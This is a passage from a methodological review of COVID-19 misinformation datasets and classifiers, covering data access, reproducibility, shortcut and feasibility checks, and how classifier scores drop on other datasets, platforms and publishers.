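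Since 2023, access has been a second obstacle. Rawa and Sienkiewicz describe how Twitter (now X), Reddit and TikTok changed their terms for outside users that year, and how researchers lost access to data they had taken for granted. X closed its free programme for academics and now charges for requests. Someone who wants to rerun a study from 2020 may have to pay for thousands of tweets without knowing how many still exist.

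When Thibault and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a large collection of misinformation datasets, they had to leave out seven tweet datasets because they couldn't retrieve the texts under the limits on X's API.

Missing tweets also change the test. ArCOV19-Rumors has 1,831 true and 1,753 false tweets. Suppose 10% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones disappeared, because platforms remove misinformation or people delete posts that turned out to be wrong. The remaining set would have 1,648 true and 1,227 false tweets, and the accuracy of always answering "true" would rise from 51% to 57%. The remaining false tweets might also be milder. A new classifier could then score higher than an old one on the same list of identifiers without being any better.

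Researchers have kept their tweets available in different ways. Haouari and colleagues later added the text of the tweets to their release. Micallef, He and colleagues (2020) studied tweets about fake cures and 5G in *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation*. On the dataset's website, they warn that changes to the API may leave users without the data, and they offer to send the full set to anyone who e-mails them, so access depends on someone replying. The tweets from the garlic study are available only on request, for privacy reasons.

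Keeping tweets in a public file so that scores can be reproduced may go against the wishes of people who have deleted them. Controlled access through a university or data archive would protect those people better than an open download and would last longer than an individual's e-mail address.

The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset avoids most of these problems because it includes the text, so a classifier that uses only the claim can be run without data from X. But Cheng and colleagues replaced the tweets' original numbers with new identifiers, so users can't easily look up the author, the pictures or the rest of the conversation. To check whether a label fits the original post, they would have to search for its wording, which works only if the post is still online.

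### What a paper has to publish

For someone else to repeat a veracity test and understand any difference in the result, a paper should come with:

- the exact data file, including any added records, with the number of claims in each class after every cleaning step
- the fold of each claim, with duplicates and close copies kept in the same fold
- the code for the whole procedure, from fine-tuning the language model to calculating the score, so that others can see whether oversampling came before or after the split
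- the version of the language model, the training settings and the random seeds, which are the numbers that fix a program's random choices
- the formula for the score, the meaning of any ± figure and the result of always choosing the largest class
- the classifier's answer for every test claim, next to the correct label

Thibault and colleagues recommend that researchers read at least 25 random examples that the method got right and 25 that it got wrong, and suggest publishing them. This check needs no computing and would quickly reveal sentences that nobody could judge, or correct answers that the classifier could have copied from a near-identical claim in its training data.

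If researchers can publish only one more file, it should be the list of the classifier's predictions on the test set. The file is small and doesn't need to contain any tweets, and others can use it to calculate accuracy, either version of macro F1, and separate scores for news and tweets. For the original classifier, the number of rows would also indicate how Cheng and colleagues built the test set. A complete list would have 6,834 rows if they tested only real claims, and about 10,743 if they balanced the data before splitting it.

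## Shortcuts in the data and claims that cannot be judged from their text

A classifier's score can be free of leakage and easy to reproduce but still have little to do with whether the claims are true. If most false claims in a dataset mention one topic and most true claims another, a classifier can score well by recognising the topic. Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with a claim's truth. Other claims are too vague for anyone to judge from the text, so a classifier can only guess their labels.

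Thibault, Peloquin-Skulski and colleagues (2024) looked for telltale words and dates, and for political leanings, in datasets of short claims in the first version of *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Datasets*. In the 2025 version they added a check of feasibility, meaning whether a claim's text gives enough information to judge its truth.

### Telltale words

For the word check, Thibault and colleagues listed the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, leaving out stop-words such as "the" and "of". They then trained a random forest to predict whether a claim was true or false from these words alone. A random forest combines the labels from many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a label. This forest has no information about word order or words outside the list. If it does much better than guessing, the frequent words are strongly associated with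 the labels.

The researchers compared the forest's macro F1 (on a 0–100 scale) with that of random guessing in proportion to class sizes, which scores about 50. They don't state a cutoff for passing. In the word and time checks, the highest score that passed was 53.7 and the lowest that failed was 60.9.

MM-COVID, a collection of COVID-19 claims in six languages, failed with a score of 77.1. The word "clinic" appears in it 134 times, always in true claims, and "India" appears 143 times, 142 of them in true claims. A program trained on these word counts would probably label as true a false claim that a clinic in India cures COVID-19 with garlic. In TruthSeeker2023, a set of tweets about US politics, "Harris" appears 2,584 times, never in a true claim.

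Some words predict a claim's label because the label depends on the claim's source. The false claims in IFND, an Indian news dataset, came from fact-checking columns. The word "fact" appears 9,384 times in the dataset, and all but 17 of these occurrences are in false claims.

### Telltale dates

The time check uses the same kind of forest but replaces the words with a date. For datasets that give dates, Thibault and colleagues counted the days since the earliest one. For tweets, they used the first three digits of each tweet's identifier, because Twitter builds it from the time of posting.

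In Twitter15 and Twitter16, datasets of 1,490 and 818 tweets, a classifier can predict many labels from the date alone. The random forest scored 85.6 on Twitter15 and 95.9 on Twitter16 using only three digits that indicate the date, and none of the tweets' text. GPT-4, which the researchers tested without training it on either dataset, scored below 67 on both.

The way the tweets were gathered probably explains this. The researchers who built Twitter15 took rumours from two rumour-tracking sites, Snopes and Emergent, and searched for matching tweets. They took ordinary news tweets from Twitter's live stream. The rumour tweets would therefore date from when each story circulated, and the ordinary ones from the days when they recorded the stream. Thibault and colleagues class half of the tweets as true, which suggests that they counted the ordinary tweets as true. A classifier that reads the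 text can use the same shortcut by recognising the events of a particular week.

The check is less sensitive for tweets from the pandemic. In 2016, a change in the third digit of a tweet's ID number corresponded to just under three days. By 2020, ID numbers were one digit longer, so the same change corresponded to about four weeks. CMU-MisCOV19, which passed with 45.6, contains tweets collected on 28 March, 15 June and 24 June 2020. The first three digits are the same for tweets posted on 15 June and 24 June.

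Thibault and colleagues did not test whether a claim's date predicts its label in the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset. They left out datasets without dates, so their copy presumably had none, although Cheng and colleagues describe a date for every tweet and for many of the news records. Cheng and colleagues' monthly figures allow a rough estimate of how well dates predict labels. Tweets received a larger share of their reactions in January than news claims did, and far fewer of the tweets are false. If the claims were spread over the months like the reactions to them, about 53% of January's settled claims would be false, compared with 71% of March's. The month would be only a modest signal, because "false" would still be the best guess in both months, but individual weeks or events could be much more predictive.

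### The COVID-19 datasets side by side

The table introduces three datasets. Check-COVID pairs claims with evidence from scientific journals. COVID-Fact combines claims from a Reddit forum with false claims that a program generated. NLP4IF-2021 contains tweets in Arabic, Bulgarian and English. The column for always choosing the larger class is calculated from the class shares that Thibault and colleagues list, and the last column gives their verdicts.

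| Dataset | Word score | Random baseline | Always the larger class | Time score | At least 75% feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Rumor Dataset | 48.9 | 50.7 | 39.8 | – | No |
| CoAID | 60.9 | 50.2 | 48.3 | 48.3 | No |
| MM-COVID | 77.1 | 51.2 | 41.8 | – | No |
| FibVID | 53.3 | 49.6 | 43.3 | 62.2 | No |
| FakeCovid | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.8 | 49.9 | No |
| Check-COVID | 44.9 | 47.3 | 33.6 | – | No |
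| COVID-Fact | 40.6 | 52.3 | 40.6 | – | No |
| NLP4IF-2021 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 48.8 | – | No |
| CMU-MisCOV19 | – | – | 47.5 | 45.6 | – |

CoAID and MM-COVID fail the word test, and FibVID fails the time test. FibVID's word score is slightly above its random baseline, but not by enough to fail. The remaining scores are at or below the baseline, though some of these passes are weak evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts. The word scores for COVID-Fact and NLP4IF-2021 and the time score for CoAID are exactly what a program gets by always choosing the larger class, so the forest probably gave almost every claim the same label.

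FakeCovid passes both checks for a similar reason. Fewer than 1% of its claims are true, so a forest has only about 65 true claims to learn from. A dataset can pass because its classes share the same vocabulary and dates, or because one class is too small for the test to detect a difference.

### What the pass on words leaves open

The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset passed the word check, yet Cheng and colleagues had already found words that occur mostly in its false claims. They ranked words by TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in some texts but rare in the rest. For the top-ranked words in false claims, 40% to 100% of occurrences were in those claims. They report that "cure" and "vaccine" appear much more often in false claims than in others, whereas "outbreak" and "cases" are frequent in the non-false claims.

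Both results can be correct, because a word that points to "false" barely changes the forest's score. About 66% of the settled claims are false, so "false" is already the best guess for a claim with no informative words. If "cure" raises the probability of "false" from 66% to 90%, the forest still predicts "false" and its macro F1 stays the same. Only words that make "true" the more likely label can improve its predictions.

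A score of 48.9 is also compatible with very different levels of skill. The table compares imaginary programs on the dataset's settled claims, of which 34% are true:

| Program | Claims it labels "true" | Share of those that are true | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 0% | – | 39.8 |
| Random, seldom "true" | 20% | 34% | 48.8 |
| Some skill, rarely "true" | 6% | 60% | 48.9 |
| Random, in proportion | 34% | 34% | 50.0 |

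The program with some skill found a real pattern in the words, since its "true" labels are right far more often than they would be by chance. It still scores below random guessing because it misses most of the true claims. Passing this test therefore rules out a blatant giveaway like those in MM-COVID, but not a weaker one.

The forest also had much less information than an ordinary text classifier. The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset has about 20 words per claim, and few of them can be among the 40 on the list. The list probably consists largely of words such as "coronavirus" that appear in every class. BERT, by contrast, uses rare words, names, punctuation, hashtags and word order. Standard stop-word lists include "not", so if the researchers used one, the forest could not distinguish "5G spreads the virus" from "5G does not spread the virus".

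The check covered only claims labelled true or false, so it provides no evidence about the unverified claims, which make up almost a quarter of the dataset and may have their own vocabulary. It also pooled the news claims and the tweets, although their class proportions differ sharply, so a classifier can score better by telling the two sources apart.

A stricter check would use every word in the dataset, include the unverified class and test each half separately. It would score the forest's probabilities as well as its final labels. Measuring how well the forest ranks false claims above true ones would show the effect of "cure" even when no label changed.

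Some predictive words are not shortcuts in the strict sense. In the first months of 2020 there was no proven cure for COVID-19, so a claim to have found one was very probably false, and a sensible reader would have used the same clue as a classifier. The clue later became unreliable. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, and a program that associated "vaccine" with falsehood could easily have rejected true reports of it.

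### Claims that nobody could judge

For the feasibility check, eight people (three of the researchers and five colleagues) rated 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, about 42 from each. They rated each claim as feasible to judge from the text alone, feasible with a web search, or not feasible even with a search. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, rated another 8,700 claims, 300 from each dataset.

Thibault and colleagues counted a dataset as passing if at least 75% of its claims were feasible to judge with a search. They call this threshold generous because a quarter of the examples could still be noise, while the difference between two classifiers is often only a couple of percentage points. Only five of the 29 datasets passed, and none of the nine COVID-19 datasets did. Four of the five consist of claims that people or programs derived from Wikipedia, quiz-style questions or search queries.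 The fifth, Climate-Fever, contains claims about climate change from the web.

The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset is among them, so more than a quarter of its claims may be impossible to judge. Thibault and colleagues show each dataset's results in a bar chart without printed percentages.

One of their infeasible examples is the claim that COVID-19 cases were rising because testing was rising. To judge it, a reader would need the place and date, which it omits, and the numbers of tests and positive results. Suppose a city doubles its weekly tests from 1,000 to 2,000. If positive results rise from 100 to 200, the share of positive tests stays at 10%, and the extra testing could explain the increase. If they rise to 400, the share doubles to 20%, and the extra testing alone does not explain the increase.

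Another example is a claim that a law let people go running during Spain's state of alarm. Thibault and colleagues class it as feasible with a search, because the country and the subject of the law are known. But Spain stopped adults from exercising outdoors in mid-March 2020 and allowed it again on 2 May, while the state of alarm was still in force. The claim was false in April and true in May, so a search would find good evidence for either verdict.

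A headline can't be checked if it leaves out the claims it refers to. MM-COVID includes "These are 6 of the main differences between flu and coronavirus", labelled true because it came from *MIT Technology Review*, but the text doesn't list the six differences. GPT-4 labelled it false on the grounds that there are more than six differences, although "6 of the main differences" doesn't exclude others. Neither label is much evidence of whether the article is accurate.

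Even a complete sentence can have the wrong label. Another item in MM-COVID is a sentence stating that Donald Trump's claim that lupus patients are not vulnerable to COVID-19 "is not true". Lupus patients are vulnerable, so the sentence is correct, but the dataset labels it false because the verdict applies to Trump's claim. The sentence can be judged from its text, but a program that judges it correctly is marked wrong.

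### What infeasible claims do to a score

Vague claims limit the accuracy a program can reach by judging truth. Suppose that a quarter of the claims in the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset are too vague to judge and that they have the same mix of labels as the rest. A program with web search that judged all the remaining claims correctly and answered "false" for the vague ones would be right about 88% of the time.

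The limit is lower for programs that do not use search. Each of the eight people, and GPT-4o-mini, rated at least half of the claims, averaged over the datasets, as infeasible to judge from the text alone. If exactly half are infeasible, the same calculation gives a limit of 76%. The text-only classifier that Rawa and Sienkiewicz trained in 2026 also reached 76%. It is unlikely to have judged every feasible claim correctly, so it probably gained part of its score from wording that correlates with the labels, whether or not that wording has anything to do with truth.

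"Unverified" may be the right label for a vague claim, and a program could learn to recognise vagueness from the text. About 23% of the dataset's claims are unverified and more than 25% are infeasible, so the two groups could overlap heavily. If they do, vague claims are a smaller problem for a three-class test than the feasibility result suggests. If most of the infeasible claims are instead labelled true or false, programs are getting credit for guesses. Rating the feasibility of a few hundred claims and comparing the ratings with the labels could settle this.

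Longer texts are easier to judge, but they can contain more shortcuts. Six of the nine datasets of articles and other long texts exceeded the 75% threshold in GPT-4o-mini's ratings. However, eight of the nine also had a word check, and six of those failed it, two with scores of 91.8.

### How far to trust the feasibility ratings

Pairs of human raters agreed on 76.9% of the claims both had rated, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.519. Thibault and colleagues call this agreement substantial, though it counts as moderate on a widely used scale for kappa. The raters disagreed on almost one claim in four, which is about the maximum share of infeasible claims that the threshold allows.

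A majority vote doesn't necessarily settle such disagreements, because a single valid counterexample is enough to make a claim ambiguous. A rater in the minority can be right if they think of two places or dates that would lead to different verdicts, even when the other raters see only one meaning. Thibault and colleagues therefore calculated the results twice, counting ties first as infeasible and then as feasible, and used the average in their main results.

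About 60% of the claims had two raters, so roughly 14% of all the claims would have ended in a tie. The choice of rule for handling ties could move an average dataset's result by about 14 percentage points. The small samples add more uncertainty. With 42 claims and a true feasibility of 75%, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. A dataset that scored just below the threshold could therefore have a true feasibility above it.

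GPT-4o-mini's larger samples reduce the margin to about five points, but its standard was looser. Under its instructions, it could rate an ambiguous claim "feasible" if there was about an even chance of working out the intended meaning. The instructions also listed the date of the statement as unknown. A program that receives the dates in the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset along with the text would have fewer infeasible claims.

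Thibault and colleagues also tested whether a dataset's share of feasible claims predicts classification performance. GPT-4o judged the truth of up to 300 claims from each dataset using web search, and also rated the claims' feasibility. Across datasets, the correlation between the share of feasible claims and macro F1 was 0.563. If all 29 datasets were included, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.25 to 0.77, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain.

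Feasibility barely predicted whether GPT-4o would judge an individual claim correctly. Its macro F1 averaged 51.4 within datasets and was 56.0 when the researchers pooled all the claims, where guessing gives 50. For example, feasibility would score about 56 if 60% of claims were feasible and a program judged 77% of those correctly but only 65% of the others.

Luck explains part of the difference, since a program can guess an infeasible claim correctly and misjudge a clear one, but these chance results average out over a whole dataset. Datasets also differ in other ways that affect both numbers. A claim written from a Wikipedia sentence is usually clear, easy to look up and correctly labelled, whereas a rumour copied from social media may be none of these. The correlation therefore doesn't show that removing infeasible claims from a dataset would raise scores by any particular amount.

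### Evaluation quality assurance

Thibault and colleagues propose that every paper on misinformation detection should justify its choice of test data, a practice they call evaluation quality assurance. They adapted the idea from datasheets, documents in which the makers of a dataset describe its contents and limits. Researchers using a dataset would report how they checked it, including tests for telltale words, dates and infeasible claims, and name the problems these checks could not rule out, such as a test limited to one country or topic. They argue that even a single paragraph of justification would be better than relying on a dataset because others have used it.

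Reading the recommended 50 random examples would quickly expose vague claims. If a quarter of the dataset could not be judged from its text, neither could about 12 of the examples. Reading is much less effective at exposing shortcuts. In Twitter16 the word "poll" appears 11 times, always in false tweets, but a random sample of 50 tweets would contain it less than once on average, so finding the pattern requires counting.

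The most useful additions for the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset would be a time check and separate word checks for the news claims and the tweets, none of which needs new labels. The time check could begin with the tweets, since some websites in the news half don't give a date.

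## How classifiers do on other datasets, topics and platforms

Yoo and KhudaBukhsh trained BERT on the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset. Its F1 for misinformation was 89.9 out of 100 on held-out claims from the same dataset, but 52.7, 45.1, 25.2 and 12.2 on four other collections of COVID-19 text. It also labelled as COVID-19 misinformation 18.3% of a million YouTube comments written before the disease was known.

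A classifier's score can fall when the test data differ from the training data in any of four ways. The claims may be new, even if the topic and platform are the same. The test data may come from another dataset, whose makers used different rules to select and label it. They may come from another platform, where people write differently, or concern another topic or period. Most published tests make several of these changes at once, so a low score rarely has a single cause.

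### New claims on the same topic

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation*, changed only the claims. They took 90 claims fact-checked in April 2020 and retrieved the 20 tweets closest in meaning to each. Volunteers sorted the tweets into eight categories, which the researchers merged into three (misinformation, debunks and everything else) for their main tests. The final dataset has 1,722 tweets.

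The researchers ran five-fold cross-validation in two ways. They first divided the tweets at random, so a typical test tweet had about 15 tweets on the same claim in the training data. They then kept all tweets about a claim in the same fold, so every test claim was new to the classifier. With the second split, BERT's macro F1 fell from 77.1 to 60.9, and three other models lost 18 or 19 points each. Random guessing would score about 33, so BERT kept a little over 60% of its advantage over guessing.

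With all eight categories, the models' scores fell from between 52 and 56 to between 26 and 28. BERT's F1 dropped only from 71.5 to 61.3 for tweets asking a question, but from 57.3 to 24.8 for irrelevant tweets. Questions look similar whatever their subject, but whether a tweet is irrelevant depends on the claim it was retrieved for, and this version of BERT received only the tweet. With random folds, it could compensate by learning which topics went with which label.

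This is a mild test, because all 90 claims date from the same month and had appeared in Britain or the United States. Later claims, such as those about vaccines, would probably have been harder. Random splits of the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset could inflate scores in the same way, but researchers would have to group its claims by story before they could measure the effect.

### Other COVID-19 datasets

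Yoo and KhudaBukhsh reduced the labels in each of five datasets to two classes, misinformation and everything else. They fine-tuned BERT on each dataset five times, with different random seeds, and averaged the scores. Training failed on the smallest dataset, which had 61 examples of misinformation, so they used it only for testing. Their class sizes for the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset imply that they left out the unverified claims.

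The table shows the results for the classifier trained on the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset. An asterisk marks figures calculated from the published scores. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages.

| Test data | Share that is misinformation | F1 for misinformation | F1 of flagging everything* | Misinformation flagged* | Other items flagged* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, held-back claims | 66% | 89.9 | 80 | 93% | 28% |
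| Tweets about fake cures and 5G | 30% | 52.7 | 46 | 58% | 26% |
| CoAID | 26% | 45.1 | 41 | 76% | 55% |
| CMU-MisCOV19 | 18% | 25.2 | 30 | 31% | 25% |
| Tweets labelled by Alam and colleagues | 6% | 12.2 | 10 | 26% | 18% |

The classifier's performance declined less than its F1 scores suggest, because misinformation is rarer in the other datasets. Even with the same error rates as on its own dataset, it would have had an F1 of only about 27 on the last set of tweets. Of the 78 points it lost there, roughly 62 come from the scarcity of misinformation and 15 from worse classification.

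As the last two columns show, the classifier flagged 93% of the misinformation and 28% of the other claims on its own dataset. On CMU-MisCOV19 it flagged 31% and 25%, so it barely distinguished the two, and its F1 was lower than that of a program that flags everything. The classifiers trained on CoAID and on the tweets about fake cures and 5G also scored no higher than that program on CMU-MisCOV19. The classifier trained on CMU-MisCOV19 itself scored 69.4.

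The table gives 26% as the false share of Yoo and KhudaBukhsh's version of CoAID. The class sizes they published would make it 74%, but their totals for the five datasets add up only if the two sizes are swapped. The F1 scores for CoAID would also be arithmetically impossible with the sizes as printed.

Warman and Kabir's cross-tests used equal numbers of true and false items, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When BERT was trained on CoAID and tested on news claims from the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, its accuracy was 54.8%, only slightly better than guessing. Two simpler networks scored 50.9% and 55.8%.

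BERT's 99.4% on CoAID after training on the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset is hard to believe, although Warman and Kabir infer from it that the rumour dataset captures CoAID's characteristics. The score is higher than the 98.2% BERT achieved when trained on CoAID itself, and the two simpler networks scored only 50.0% and 49.1% on the same test. It also conflicts with Yoo and KhudaBukhsh's audit, in which the same kind of classifier flagged more than half of CoAID's accurate items. A mistake in assembling the data, such as including CoAID items in the training set, is a more likely explanation than successful transfer.

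### From 98 to 34 on another set of tweets

*Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (Bang, Ishii and colleagues, 2021) reports an even larger drop. Bang, Ishii and colleagues trained several language models on 6,420 posts and articles from a 2021 competition. The best one, RoBERTa-large, had an F1 (averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size) of 98.13 on the competition's test set, but 33.65 on tweets from the collection by Alam and colleagues. A version of BERT trained with a method designed to tolerate wrong labels had the highest score of the fully trained models on those tweets, 38.18.

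The second set's test portion has only 200 tweets, 28 of them fake. RoBERTa-large correctly labelled 99% of the fake tweets but only 20% of the real ones, so about five in six of its "fake" labels were wrong. A classifier that labelled every tweet real would have scored nearly 80.

Word frequencies in the two datasets may explain these errors. In the competition data, the most frequent words in real posts include "cases", "tests", "deaths" and "total", as one would expect from official updates. "Virus" is among the ten most frequent words in the fake posts but not in the real ones. In the second dataset, it is among the top ten for both. A classifier that had learned to treat official statistics as real and other talk of the virus as fake would make these errors.

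Training on the full competition data lowered the model's score on the second set from 46.24, with no such training, to 33.65. Bang and colleagues then kept only the 64 training examples they estimated to be most helpful. The score on the second set rose to 54.33, compared with 45.45 for 64 examples chosen at random, while the score on the competition data fell to 87.69. Some of the gain on the second set came from using labelled tweets from that set to choose the 64 examples.

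### A study that stays within each dataset

In *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, Wahle, Ashok and colleagues (2022) compared 15 language models on five datasets. For each dataset, they fine-tuned every model on 80% of the documents and tested it on the other 20%. Despite the paper's title, they did not test how well a classifier trained on one dataset does on another. BART, one of the models, has a macro F1 of 96 on CoAID and 83 on a news dataset called COVID19FN, but these scores come from two separately trained classifiers.

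The study found that no single pretrained model was the best starting point for every dataset. A model pretrained on COVID-19 tweets did best on CMU-MisCOV19, with 58, and worst on COVID19FN, with 40. Extra pretraining on COVID-19 text gave no general advantage.

The datasets Wahle and colleagues used have different labels, so they could not simply have swapped the test sets. One dataset, for example, labels tweets as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a drug treatment. A classifier trained on it cannot classify an article as true or false.

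### YouTube comments from before the pandemic

Testing a classifier on a new platform usually requires people to label posts from it. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh avoided most of this work by using posts written before COVID-19 appeared. None of these posts could contain misinformation about the disease, so any post that a classifier flags is a false alarm.

The study used 33.3 million comments on videos from four American news channels (CNN, Fox News, MSNBC and One America News Network), posted between January 2014 and November 2020. It sampled a million comments at random from each side of 12 December 2019, which it treated as the start of the outbreak.

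| Training data | Flagged before the outbreak | Flagged after it |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about fake cures and 5G | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| CMU-MisCOV19 | 7.6% | 6.9% |
| COVID-19 Rumor Dataset | 18.3% | 18.8% |
| CoAID | 62.2% | 60.5% |

The share of comments flagged by each of the four classifiers hardly changed when the pandemic arrived. The one trained on the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset flagged nearly one comment in five both before and after. If it had been responding mainly to misinformation about the virus, its rate should have been almost zero before the pandemic and risen afterwards.

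To find the correct rate of misinformation for the second period, the researchers labelled 5,000 of the later comments by hand. Two annotators worked independently, with a kappa of 0.82. Of the comments, 83 contained COVID-19 misinformation and 4,904 did not, and the researchers discarded 13 they could not settle. The rate was about 1.7%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points.

The classifier trained on tweets about fake cures and 5G flagged 2.0% of the later comments, but most of those flags may be false alarms, even though the rate looks accurate by this standard. It had also flagged 1.7% of the earlier comments, all of them wrongly.

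The test changes the subject as well as the platform, because viewers of news channels also comment on elections, sport and other subjects. A platform could avoid many false alarms by first discarding comments that don't mention the virus, but it would then miss misinformation that refers to the virus indirectly. The audit gives no separate rate for comments about the pandemic. Training on the news half of the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset and testing on its tweets would measure the platform's effect more cleanly, since the same team labelled both.

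### What a flag is worth

The rate of flagged comments puts a limit on precision. Suppose the classifier trained on the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset found 90% of the misinformation on YouTube, which is generous given its results on other datasets. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{rate of misinformation}\times\text{recall}}{\text{rate of flagged comments}}=\frac{0.017\times 0.90}{0.188}\approx 0.08$$

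In a million comments, about 17,000 would contain misinformation, and the classifier would find 15,300 of them. It would also flag about 172,700 comments that contain no misinformation. Only about 8% of its flags would be correct, or 9% if it found all 17,000.

In this example, the classifier wrongly flags 17.6% of harmless comments. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, that rate could be no higher than about 1.6%. Testing within the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset doesn't reveal the problem, because two-thirds of the dataset's settled claims are false, so most flags are correct even if the classifier flags too much.

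### Adding old comments to the training data

Yoo and KhudaBukhsh attribute the false alarms to the small size and narrow range of the training data. A few thousand examples can show a classifier what misinformation looks like, but not the variety of posts that aren't misinformation, which they call "anticontent". Their remedy uses old comments again, this time for training:

1. Train BERT on the five COVID-19 datasets combined.
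2. Use it to score the million comments from before the outbreak.
3. Take the 500 comments that it rates most likely to be misinformation and add them to the training data as "not misinformation".
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat until its score on the development set falls.

The added comments need no manual labelling because their dates determine their labels. In a sample of 200, the exceptions were two comments that contained misinformation about other diseases, including a claim that linked flu shots and Bill Gates to population control.

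The process stopped after two rounds, with 1,000 comments added. The researchers compared the result with simpler ways of adding 1,000 comments:

| Training data | F1, weighted by class size | Flagged before the outbreak | Flagged after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets combined | 87.7 | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| With 1,000 random old comments | 93.3 | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| With 1,000 random comments from the pandemic | 93.7 | 3.4% | 4.0% |
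| With the 1,000 worst false alarms, added together | 94.9 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| With the worst false alarms, added in two rounds | 95.2 | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Adding ordinary old comments, chosen at random, produces three-quarters of the gain in F1. Choosing the worst false alarms matters more for the false alarm rate, which it cuts from 3.7% to under 1%. The researchers drew the 1,000 added comments from the same million they used to measure this rate, but the overlap is only 0.1% of the total, so it can't explain much of the improvement.

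The approach in the third row is useful for subjects with no clear starting date. The researchers labelled random comments from the pandemic as "not misinformation" without reading them. At the measured rate of misinformation, about 17 in 1,000 would have been mislabelled, but the classifier still improved.

The combined test set has 5,634 items without misinformation and 558 with it, so a program that never flagged anything would have an F1 score of 86.7. The original classifier scored only one point higher. About 80% of the test items are YouTube comments, so the gain mostly reflects fewer false alarms on YouTube, which supplied the extra training data. The results don't show whether the classifier became better at telling true claims about COVID-19 from false ones, or whether it would do as well on a third platform.

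Before the remedy, only one of the five highest-scoring comments was about COVID-19. The others were about subjects such as Ronald Reagan and the arms trade. After the first round, all five were about the virus, including one claiming that an American university had created it.

### Tweets about garlic

A classifier can also fail on a narrow subject within the pandemic. *Fine-Tuning BERT Models to Classify Misinformation on Garlic and COVID-19 on Twitter* tested five models on 1,778 tweets that mentioned both garlic and the virus. About 43.5% of the tweets claimed that garlic prevents or treats COVID-19, which the researchers counted as misinformation.

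After training on the true and false claims in the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, the five models classified garlic tweets with 62.0% to 64.7% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for always answering "other". Their best F1 for misinformation was 58.9, slightly below the 61 from labelling every tweet as misinformation. When trained on 4,151 other garlic tweets, the same models reached 88.7% to 91.1% accuracy. A simple word-counting program trained on garlic tweets reached 83.9%, so suitable training data mattered more here than the choice of model.

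The researchers point out that the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset has only 35 sentences about garlic, all of them false. This lack of relevant examples explains the smallest model's errors better than a learned shortcut that treats any mention of garlic as a sign of falsehood. That shortcut would have made the model flag nearly every tweet, but it found only about 29% of the misinformation, as calculated from its accuracy of 62.0% and F1 of 39.9.

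Unfamiliar language doesn't explain much either, because pretraining on tweets helped very little. After training on the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, the three models pretrained on tweets had accuracies of 62.2% to 64.7%, and the other two, pretrained on books and Wikipedia, had accuracies of 62.0% and 62.1%.

### Other subjects, years and publishers

The strongest evidence against a general collapse in performance comes from misinfo-general, a much larger dataset of 4.2 million news articles from 488 publishers between 2017 and 2022. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) assembled it for *Yesterday's News* and labelled each article reliable or unreliable according to its publisher's rating on the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They then trained a language model, DeBERTa, and tested it on articles that differed from the training data in one respect at a time.

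They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the predicted labels follow the correct ones. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| What is new in the test | Familiar material | New material |
|---|---|---|
| Event: articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
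| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Other questionable publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |

A classifier trained without any articles about COVID-19 did as well on such articles as on familiar material. This test and the one by Jiang and colleagues measure different abilities, so their results need not conflict, although they appear to. In misinfo-general, each article takes its publisher's label, and many of the same publishers wrote about both the pandemic and earlier events. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers covered the pandemic in much the same way as those earlier events. A classifier can therefore do well on articles about the pandemic by recognising a publisher's style, which is the usual weakness of source-based labels.

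The labels are also a rough guide to whether an individual article is credible. The researchers read 157 articles, sampled across types of publisher and political leaning, and judged only 30 to be probably or almost certainly not credible. Of those 30, 26 came from publishers rated as questionable or as promoting conspiracy theories or pseudoscience.

Classifier scores drop more on new publishers than on a new event, especially if the publishers differ politically from those in the training data. The classifier trained on left-leaning and centrist publishers scored about two-thirds lower on right-leaning ones. A platform that used it would treat outlets differently according to their politics, and an average score over all publishers would hide this.

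Time affects scores less than one might expect. A classifier trained on articles from 2020 scored 0.47 on articles from that year and from 2021, and 0.45 on those from 2022. All classifiers trained on other years had difficulty with articles from 2017, possibly because these came from a different mix of publishers.

Variety in the training data helped a lot. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained on only the most prolific publisher of each type, the loss on new publishers grew from 0.1 to about 0.5. CoAID also lacks variety, since its true articles all come from nine outlets. This may be why Yoo and KhudaBukhsh's classifier, trained on CoAID, flagged most YouTube comments, which look nothing like articles from a health website.

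### Fact-checking systems in 2026

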